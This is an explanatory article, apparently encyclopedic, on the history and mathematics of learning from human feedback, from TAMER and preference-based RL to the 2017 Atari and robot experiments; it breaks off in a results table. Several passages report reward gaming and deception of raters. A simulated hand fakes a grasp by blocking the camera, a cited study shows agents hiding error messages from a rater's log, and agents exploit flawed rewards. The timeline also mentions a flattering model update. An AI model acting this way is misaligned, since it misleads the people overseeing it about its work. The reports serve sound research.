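# Learning from human feedback in language model training, from preference-based reinforcement learning to instruction following

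## Basic terms for training on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a computer system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict their picks, and the system then learns to produce outputs that this network scores highly. Researchers first applied the method to video games and simulated robots. In 2019 they began applying it to language models, which generate text by predicting one small piece at a time. RLHF became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had used the method to train the chatbot. It is now one part of what developers call post-training, which is all the training that follows a language model's long first stage of learning to predict text.

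Most of the vocabulary is older than language models. It comes from reinforcement learning and from the statistics of taste tests and tournaments.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error. It observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an *action* and receives a number called the *reward*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the room temperature, the possible actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

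The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. An untrained thermostat might switch the heater on with probability one half whatever the temperature. A sensible policy switches it on below 70 and off otherwise. Suppose the heater warms the room by 2 degrees per step and the room loses 1 degree per step without it. From 65 degrees the sensible policy then gives the temperatures 65, 67, 69, 71, 70 and the rewards 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Such a run of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and its total reward, here 3, is its *return*. A random policy that happened to choose off, on, off, on would pass through 65, 64, 66, 65, 67 and collect nothing. Training consists of running many trajectories and shifting the policy's probabilities towards the actions that led to high returns. In symbols, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

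$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the thermostat's return of 3 falls to about 2.2.

Someone has to write the reward, which takes one line for a thermostat but is much harder for many other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings and it is unclear how to begin writing one. A rough formula is easy to write, but it often produces behaviour that scores well and still isn't what the writer wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023)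 mentions agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

A good summary is also hard to define with a reward function. If the reward counts the words that a summary shares with the article, copying the first paragraph scores well. If it also deducts points for length, a summary that omits the main finding may score higher than one that includes it. Readers want accuracy, coverage and brevity, but the right balance varies by article, and nobody has a formula for it.

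People can still recognise a good summary when they see one, and there are several ways to use that ability. They can write examples for the system to imitate, but only if they can do the task themselves, and few people could demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a non-human body should move. A system that only imitates also struggles to outperform its demonstrators. People can instead watch the system and reward it themselves, but reinforcement learning with neural networks may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can practically supervise. RLHF avoids this problem with a *reward model*, a network that learns from a limited number of human judgements to score any output and then provides the rewards during training. The people who supply the judgements are *raters*, also called labelers, annotators or contractors.

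### Why raters compare outputs

A *comparison* is a rater's choice of the best of two or more outputs, and it has become the standard form of feedback in RLHF. Raters could instead score each summary out of ten, but one rater's 7 is another's 5, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. Kaufmann and colleagues write that a judgement of a single item has no grounding, so its consistency depends entirely on the rater. When a rater compares two summaries of the same article, each provides a reference point for judging the other.

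Some rating forms use a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while others use an eight-point scale with no middle option. Lambert notes that developers often reduce these answers to a plain choice of A or B before they train the reward model.

A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information and does not record which feature of the preferred summary decided it. If the more accurate summaries in a batch are also longer, a reward model can fit the choices just as well by scoring length. The choice is also purely relative, so the preferred summary may still contain errors.

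### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each output, and raters supply only choices. The usual bridge is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in the journal *Biometrika* in 1952. It had nothing to do with computers: Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, a later review, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable areas of application. The model assigns each item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that the chance of A winning against B is A's share of the two strengths:

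$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. For training it is more convenient to have scores that can take any value, negative ones included, so researchers write each strength as $p = e^{r}$ and work with the score $r$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. If it is higher by 2, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.135), or 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one defeats the other.

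The Bradley-Terry model rests on a strong assumption about people. If raters prefer A to B by a score difference of 1, or 73% of the time, and B to C by the same amount, they must prefer A to C by 2, or 88% of the time. The model cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also does not distinguish between a group in which every rater picks the short summary 73% of the time and one in which 73% of raters always pick the short summary and 27% always pick the long one. Researchers keep the model mainly because it is simple and works well enough. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) defines a measure of simplicity for models of paired comparison and shows that, under plausible constraints, Bradley-Terry is the simplest.

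In RLHF the scores are unknown at the start and the choices are the data. The reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer at the end, which turns the network's internal representation of a text into a single number. Write $r_\theta(x, y)$ for the score it gives to answer $y$ to request $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. For each comparison, with $y_c$ the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, training computes the *cross-entropy loss*:

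$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x,\,y_c)\; -\; r_\theta(x,\,y_r))}}$$

The loss on a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the wrong choice.

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B |
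|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all comparisons, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. For each comparison, the size of the gradient on the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the answer the rater rejected. If A's score is higher by 1, this is 0.27 when the rater picks A and 0.73 when the rater picks B, so choices to which the model gave a low probability move the scores most. Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side. A tie then gives an average loss of 0.81 at a score difference of 1, against 0.69 for equal scores, so training on ties draws the two scores together.

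### A language model as a policy

A language model reads text as a string of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. This makes it a policy. The state is the prompt (the user's request) plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory ends when the answer does. How the state changes doesn't have to be learned, because the next state is always the current text with the new token added. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.36.

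The reward model scores the answer once, when it is finished, based on the prompt and the full text. For this reason Lambert treats the entire answer as a single action, with no discounting. The return is the same whether the answer is treated as one action or as a sequence of token choices. A single score doesn't show which of several hundred tokens contributed to it, so the training algorithm has to estimate this statistically over many answers.

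Training starts from a *base model*, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token of text, rather than from a random policy like the thermostat's. When asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it further with the same prediction objective, but on prompts paired with good responses. Each example teaches the model to imitate one particular answer, token by token. After this stage, it answers "Paris". Reinforcement learning then trains the model on answers it writes itself, using scores that rank them.

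Most early RLHF on language models used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between sampling outputs from the policy and taking several small steps that make better-than-expected outputs more likely and the others less likely. To keep each round of steps from changing the policy too much, it removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, above or below its old value.

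PPO limits the change in each round, but many small rounds can still add up to a large departure from the model that training began with. The usual measure of that departure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. In words: draw outputs from the new model, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each is under the new model than under the old one, and average. Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no", the old model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the new model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

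$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

A smaller shift, to 0.6 and 0.4, gives 0.02, and two identical models give 0. The order of the models matters, since averaging over the old model's outputs in the first example gives 0.51. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. This KL penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

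### Ten cases in order

- **2009–2011:** people teach small agents by rating their actions, and later by comparing their behaviour.
- **2017:** raters compare short clips of Atari games and simulated robots.
- **2019:** OpenAI researchers carry the method over to a language model, GPT-2.
- **2020:** raters compare summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit.
- **2021:** the tasks grow to summaries of whole books and answers researched on the web, which raters cannot easily check.
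- **2021:** instruction tuning teaches models to follow instructions from worked examples, without any comparisons.
- **2022:** InstructGPT combines example answers, a reward model and PPO to train a model on users' requests.
- **2022:** chat assistants have to be helpful and also refuse harmful requests.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI releases an update to its model GPT-4o that flatters users.
- **2022–2026:** newer methods replace the human rater, the reward model or the reinforcement learning step.

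## Teaching simple agents by ratings and comparisons before 2017

Before 2017, researchers tested learning from human judgements mostly on small problems, such as playing Tetris, driving a simulated car out of a valley or steering a robot through a maze. In some studies a person rated the agent's actions as it took them, and in others the person compared two pieces of behaviour.

### Rating single actions

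*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) trained a Tetris-playing agent that had no access to the game's score. A person watched the agent play and approved or disapproved of its moves. The agent learned to predict this feedback and always made the move with the highest prediction. Earlier systems had passed people's feedback straight to a reinforcement learning algorithm as a reward. A TAMER agent models the feedback, so it can keep playing by the trainer's standards after the trainer leaves.

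In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall onto a board, and a row disappears when it is full. For each piece the agent chose a final resting place from a list of legal ones. It described the board with about twenty numbers, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). Its predicted feedback $\hat H$ for a placement was a weighted sum of the changes $\Delta f_i$ that the placement would make to these numbers. After the trainer gave feedback $h$, the agent adjusted each weight $w_i$ in proportion to the error of its prediction:

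$$\hat H = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta f_i \qquad\qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(h - \hat H)\,\Delta f_i$$

Suppose all weights start at 0 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. The agent drops a piece that creates one hole and raises the tallest column by 2, and the trainer disapproves, so $h = -1$. The weight for holes becomes −0.1 and the weight for the tallest column becomes −0.2. The agent now predicts feedback of −0.3 for a placement that would only create three holes and −0.2 for one that would only raise the tallest column by 1, so it prefers the second. If the trainer gives no feedback, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

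Nine people each trained an agent, and four of them had no computer science background. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. The other methods in the table learned from the game itself, without a trainer.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed to reach the best |
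|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The human trainers made learning much faster, but the agents still fell far short of the best Tetris play. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent any further. Knox and Stone suspected that the fixed step size limited the agent. They also thought that a weighted sum of board features might be good enough to describe a strong policy but too crude to predict a person's feedback.

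A TAMER agent maximises only the feedback it expects for its next action, so the discount factor $\gamma$ in the return formula is 0. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, justify this by arguing that the trainer already considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. The agent then doesn't have to work out which of its past moves led to a good or bad result, and learning becomes an ordinary prediction problem.

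The drawback is that the agent can look no further ahead than its trainer. If a placement helps only twenty pieces later, the trainer has to recognise its value at once, or the agent learns to avoid it. Trainers also can't reward a strategy they don't know is good. Knox and Stone left open how to handle tasks where the trainer cannot judge an action soon after it happens because the behaviour is hidden or its results come late.

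Trainers also can't rate individual actions in fast tasks. In the Mountain Car problem, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out, and the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone therefore spread each key press evenly over the actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, which covers three or four of them. They tested this with nineteen trainers and compared the results with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Over the first five attempts, the agents with human trainers did better than a version of Sarsa tuned for twenty attempts, and afterwards the two were about equal. Results depended heavily on the trainer, and agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than Sarsa.

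Trainers' standards may also rise as the agent improves. A placement that leaves one hole may earn approval in the first game and disapproval in the third. For TAMER these are contradictory labels on the same move, and the newer ones gradually overwrite the older. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues proposed an algorithm called COACH that interprets feedback as a comment on the agent's current policy. Approval means that the action was better than what the agent usually does in that state, and disapproval that it was worse. Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of this difference, the *advantage*:

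$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onward. If an action leads to a return of 6 and the agent usually gets 4 in that state, the advantage is +2 and the trainer approves. Once the agent usually gets 8, the same action has an advantage of −2 and the trainer disapproves, which is consistent with the earlier approval.

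COACH uses feedback to raise or lower the action's probability directly, without a model that predicts the feedback. Training therefore stops when the trainer leaves, and old feedback loses its meaning as the policy changes. RLHF kept TAMER's idea of predicting human judgements with a model, but fitted the model to comparisons.

### Comparing actions, runs and clips

In preference-based reinforcement learning, comparisons rather than a numerical reward define the agent's goal. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts the methods by what they learn: a policy, a model that predicts preferences, or a numerical utility for the agent to maximise.

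Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed tasks where any numerical reward would be arbitrary. In cancer treatment, for example, a high dose of a drug shrinks the tumour but poisons the patient. To use a conventional reward, the designer must assign a number to the patient's death, and that guess affects which treatment comes out as best. With comparisons, the designer can rank a treatment that ends in death below one that the patient survives, without assigning a number to either.

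Their method compares the actions available in one state. The program tries each action, follows its current policy to the end of the task, and ranks the actions by how these runs turn out. It then learns to predict the ranking in states it has not tried, and its new policy takes the top-ranked action. Because the program produces the comparisons itself, nobody has to choose which questions to ask an expert. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli pointed out in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) that an earlier version relied on a known reward function and involved no expert. That version therefore showed that a program could learn from rankings, without showing that people could supply them.

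Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, asked an expert to judge whole runs. They were interested in swarms of small robots, where an expert may recognise when the swarm behaves well without knowing what any single robot should do. In their method, a robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks the run against earlier ones. The robot learns from these rankings to score runs, uses the scores to search for a better policy, and demonstrates that policy next.

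Akrour and colleagues described each run by grouping similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and recording the share of time the robot spent in each. The run's score is a weighted sum of these shares, and training searches for small weights that score each preferred run at least 1 higher than the run it was compared with. Suppose there are two clusters, open floor and near a wall. Run A spends 80% of its time on open floor and 20% near a wall, run B spends 30% and 70%, and the expert prefers A. The smallest weights that put A ahead by 1 are +1 for open floor and −1 for near a wall, so A scores 0.6 and B scores −0.4. A new run with 90% of its time on open floor would score 0.8.

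Readings that have never occurred have a weight of zero, so the score alone gives the robot no reason to explore. The robot therefore chose its next demonstration using the score plus a bonus for differing from earlier runs. In one experiment, a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors, controlled by a neural network with 121 weights, had to cross a maze. It reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings directly, without a learned score. With the learned score, the expert had fewer demonstrations to judge because the robot could try out 70 policies on its own between demonstrations and show only the best. Akrour and colleagues also tried to predict the rankings from the network's weights instead of the robot's behaviour, but this barely worked, since a tiny change in one weight can completely change what the robot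 does.

Their next method was meant to get by with fewer questions. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, consider all the scoring weights $w$ that are consistent with the expert's answers so far. For a candidate run $u$ and the best earlier run $u^*$, they calculate the expected value of whichever the expert would keep:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max\left(\langle w, u\rangle,\; \langle w, u^*\rangle\right)\right]$$

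Here $\langle w, u\rangle$ is the score of run $u$ under the weights $w$. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely and the best earlier run scores 5 under both. A cautious candidate scores 6 under both, so its expected value is 6. A risky candidate scores 9 under the first set and 1 under the second. Its average score is 5, but the expert would keep the earlier run if the second set were correct, so its expected value is (9 + 5)/2, or 7. The program therefore demonstrates the risky run. Calculating the expected value exactly was too slow for realistic problems, so APRIL approximates it.

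Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on the cancer problem, which they extended from six months to twelve and from four possible doses to a continuous range. After about 15 comparisons, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. The older method reached the same performance in two rounds on the cancer problem and about seven on Mountain Car, but it started with an expert's solution. Both tasks were small, since the policy received two numbers at each step, such as the car's position and speed.

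Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that an expert who ranks whole runs may be reacting to a small part of each. Wilson and colleagues instead asked the expert to compare pairs of short clips that begin in the same state. The clips were 10 steps long in three of their four test problems. In the fourth, riding a bicycle, they were 300 steps long, which was only a few seconds.

Wilson and colleagues learned a probability distribution over policies. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the clip closer to what that policy would have done. The probability of each answer depends on the difference between the two clips' distances from the target policy, much as in the Bradley-Terry model but with a normal curve in place of the logistic function. Each answer updates the distribution. To find a question, the program draws two policies from the current distribution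 and runs both from the same state. If the clips differ enough, the expert chooses between them; otherwise the program tries another state. A second strategy, which takes more computation, picks the candidate question whose answer is expected to change the distribution most. Both strategies could be much more efficient than choosing questions at random.

The model measures closeness to a target policy, so it scores a clip lower for reaching an equally good result by a different route. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and a way to choose useful states. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) objected that this takes considerable knowledge of the problem, but they conceded that the long runs in their own earlier work made ranking mistakes more likely.

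*Programming by Feedback* therefore includes a model of the user's mistakes. If the true difference in value between two runs is $z$, the user answers correctly whenever its size exceeds a threshold $\delta$. For smaller differences, the chance of preferring the first run is

$$P = \frac{\delta + z}{2\delta}$$

With a threshold of 2 and a difference of 1, the user picks the better run 75% of the time, close to the 73% under the Bradley-Terry model. At a difference of 3, the user is always right in this model but still errs about 5% of the time under Bradley-Terry. The program isn't given the threshold and lets it vary from one answer to the next, so a single bad mistake cannot rule out the user's true preferences. The user compares each new run with their memory of the best earlier one. Akrour and colleagues report that a handful of interactions was enough to solve some benchmark problems,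 and they also used the method to program Nao, a real humanoid robot.

### Obstacles to larger tasks

These methods depended on compact descriptions of behaviour. The TAMER agent described the board using features from earlier Tetris research. Akrour and colleagues avoided hand-made features by clustering sensor readings, but the number of clusters grows exponentially as the distinctions become finer. This was manageable with eight infrared sensors, but would not be with video game images, which each have thousands of pixels.

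The experiments also provided less evidence about human judges than the small numbers of comparisons suggest. In the maze experiment and the tests of APRIL, a fixed rule replaced the human expert. In the cancer problem, the rule preferred the treatment with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. Wilson and colleagues also used an automated expert, with a target policy they had designed by hand. It could make random errors, but it did not simulate boredom or changes in preference. The counts of 15 or 39 comparisons therefore show how much information the algorithms needed, and people might have needed more questions to provide it.

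The amount of human time these methods needed was another obstacle. A TAMER trainer had to watch the agent while it learned, which was acceptable for five games of Tetris but not for much longer training. The maze robot could use a learned score to practise between questions, but an expert would still have had to watch runs of up to 2,000 steps. Christiano and colleagues later combined short clips with a reward model that could learn from raw video.

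## The 2017 Atari and simulated-robot experiments

In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could teach neural networks to play video games and control simulated robots by comparing short clips of the networks' behaviour. They combined the learned score from Akrour and colleagues with the clip comparisons from Wilson and colleagues, but did not use hand-made descriptions of behaviour.

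### Three processes side by side

The method consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from this behaviour and shows them to a rater. The rater picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
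3. The program refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the new version supplies the rewards for the first process.

The rater judges a whole clip, but the reward model assigns a number $\hat r$ to every step. A clip's score in the Bradley-Terry model is the sum of these numbers, $\sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$, where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent observes and does at step $t$. When the rater picks the first clip, training raises the reward of every step in it and lowers the reward of every step in the second, because the rater doesn't say which moment decided the choice. Over many comparisons, a step that appears equally often in chosen and rejected clips gains no reward overall. A step in which the ball passes the opponent's paddle appears mostly in chosen clips, so its reward rises.

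In the Atari experiments, the first 500 comparisons used behaviour from an untrained policy that moved at random. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, to about half its initial level after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that recent behaviour had enough weight.

Christiano and colleagues also removed other clues to the goal. They covered the score on the Atari screens and kept the agent from seeing when a game ended. The standard robot tasks end an attempt when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn to stay upright from this alone. The researchers replaced that rule with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about like any other reward.

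### Choosing questions and allowing for mistakes

Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models, each to its own random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their outputs to get the reward. They also used the models to choose which pairs of clips to show the rater. The program drew ten times as many pairs as the rater would see, had each model predict the rater's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the three models give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred in one pair, and all give it 50% in another. The program would choose the first pair, where at least two of the models must be wrong, over the second, where all three agree that the clips are equally good.

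Raters sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The Bradley-Terry model treats such a mistake as almost impossible, so a single one can distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted chance $P$ to

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

The predicted probability now stays between 5% and 95%. If the better clip's score is 10 points higher and the rater picks the other clip by mistake, the ordinary loss is 10 and its gradient on the score difference is almost 1. With the allowance for random answers, the loss is about 3 and the gradient is below 0.001, so the mistake barely changes the scores.

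The raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, and they took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. Their instructions told them to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and listed good and bad events for each game. In Pong, for example, getting the ball past the opponent was good and missing it was bad. The experiments therefore tested whether people could pass on a goal they had been given, rather than whether the method could discover what they wanted.

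### Results on tasks with a known score

All the benchmark tasks had a built-in reward, which Christiano and colleagues used to measure performance but hid from the agents that learned from comparisons. Some of these agents learned from human comparisons and others from *synthetic* ones, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher built-in reward. For comparison, they also trained agents directly on that reward.

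Raters supplied 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, such as balancing a pendulum or making a four-legged robot run. This was enough for the method to nearly match training on the true reward. Human comparisons were usually 50 to 100 percent as efficient as synthetic ones. On the four-legged robot task, they worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because raters were asked to prefer an upright robot, which helped it learn to run.

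With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents even did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a success. A conference reviewer was unconvinced, since the comparisons contain less information than the reward that produced them. In the published version, the researchers added that the scale of the rewards or a bonus for varied behaviour might also explain the difference.

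The seven Atari games were harder, and each took 5,500 human comparisons. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or approach training on the game's score. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on synthetic comparisons improved a great deal but never matched those trained on the score. On most games, human comparisons did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones.

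In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback beat one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm, and did about as well as one trained on the score with a different algorithm, DQN. The player has to overtake other cars, which an agent that steers at random seldom manages, so the score gives it little to learn from. Raters tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, where the player hops across a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips were too confusing to judge.

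Each result with human comparisons comes from a single training run, whereas those with synthetic comparisons are averages of three runs on Atari and five on the robots. Reinforcement learning results can vary widely between identical runs. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz describes spending eight months and about $850 in computing costs on his own version of the method. Settings that had worked on a simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, succeeded in only one of three repeats. The Enduro success and the Qbert failure could therefore be partly due to luck.

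### Cost and novelty

A person making 5,500 comparisons judged clips containing 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps in an Atari run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing, for roughly a day on a rented machine, and about $36 in labour, for five hours of rating at the US minimum wage. Since labour already cost about as much as computing, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons much further. That calculation depends on judgements that take a few seconds and need no expertise.

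By asking people to compare short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, whose expert ranked whole runs, and used less than ten times as much human time. Unlike Wilson and colleagues, they didn't need to restart the simulator from a chosen state, and they tested the method with real people.

Two of the three conference reviewers saw little new in the paper, and one of them called it a trivial extension of existing methods. The third expected it to attract a lot of attention. The separate parts of the algorithm were indeed familiar, but there had been no evidence that they would work together when used with deep neural networks, thousands of human answers and tasks as complex as Atari games.

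### Behaviours without a built-in reward

Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours for which the simulators had no reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. A robot trained with a reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand also flipped, but less elegantly.

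Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background disrupted it. This behavior is evidence that the reward model learned from the raters' choices and did not simply recover the game's score.

The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves and judged the results by watching videos, so these demonstrations are weaker evidence that non-experts can teach a new behaviour. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, described the results as limited to very simple environments. He thought the method could be useful for tasks where success is hard to quantify, such as writing and technical support.

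### What happened without each part

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time and training new agents with synthetic comparisons. Choosing questions by how much the three reward models disagreed was of doubtful benefit and made results worse on some tasks.

Clips were much more useful than single frames, which would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results on the robot tasks. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, their answering time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range.

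They also fitted the reward model directly to the true total reward of each clip, as if raters could give exact scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the exact totals were hard to predict. Neither did consistently better on Atari.

Performance was poor when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. A reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the goal. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so early clips probably show often that missing the ball is bad but rarely that getting it past the opponent is good.

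*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) described a second way for this to go wrong. As the agent explores, it reaches situations that no rater has judged, where the reward model may predict too high a reward. The agent then learns to seek out those situations. If raters keep judging clips during training, they soon see the new behaviour and can mark it down. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to give feedback during training rather than entirely before it.

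### The hand that seemed to grasp

Continued feedback doesn't help if the rater cannot see what went wrong. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only looked as if it was holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

In the Pong experiment, the reward model failed to predict how raters would have judged long rallies. With the robot hand, it may have predicted the raters' judgements perfectly, but the raters themselves were mistaken. More comparisons from the same camera would only have confirmed that the trick worked. Adding the white lines solved the problem, but someone first had to notice it and know what information the raters lacked.

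*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a later theoretical study of raters who see only part of what happens, gives examples in which training improves the evidence that reaches the rater but not necessarily the agent's work. The agent works in a computer terminal, and the rater reads a log of each command's output. In one example, the agent can keep error messages out of the log, and under some conditions RLHF teaches it to do so because the rater then overestimates its work. If the rater would otherwise underestimate its work, the agent may instead learn to fill the log with unnecessary detail to prove that it did the job, even though this makes its work worse.

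### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons alone also give an agent little help in finding good behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must complete a long series of moves before scoring anything. Two clips of an agent early in training are likely to be equally uneventful, so the rater has no basis for preferring one. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues addressed this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) by starting with examples of expert play.

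The later experiments used nine games: six from the 2017 experiments, plus Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are especially hard to explore. An expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each. The policy first learned to imitate these recordings and then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons between clips. In some experiments, the program also paired clips of the early policy with clips of the expert and marked the expert's as better, which produced up to 1,000 extra comparisons without any work by a rater.

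With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games. The demonstrations made a large difference on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. Without them, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly.

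The table gives average scores for agents that learned from demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic comparisons and the automatic comparisons. The last column shows results for the same learning algorithm with demonstrations and the game's own score.

| Game | Expert | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
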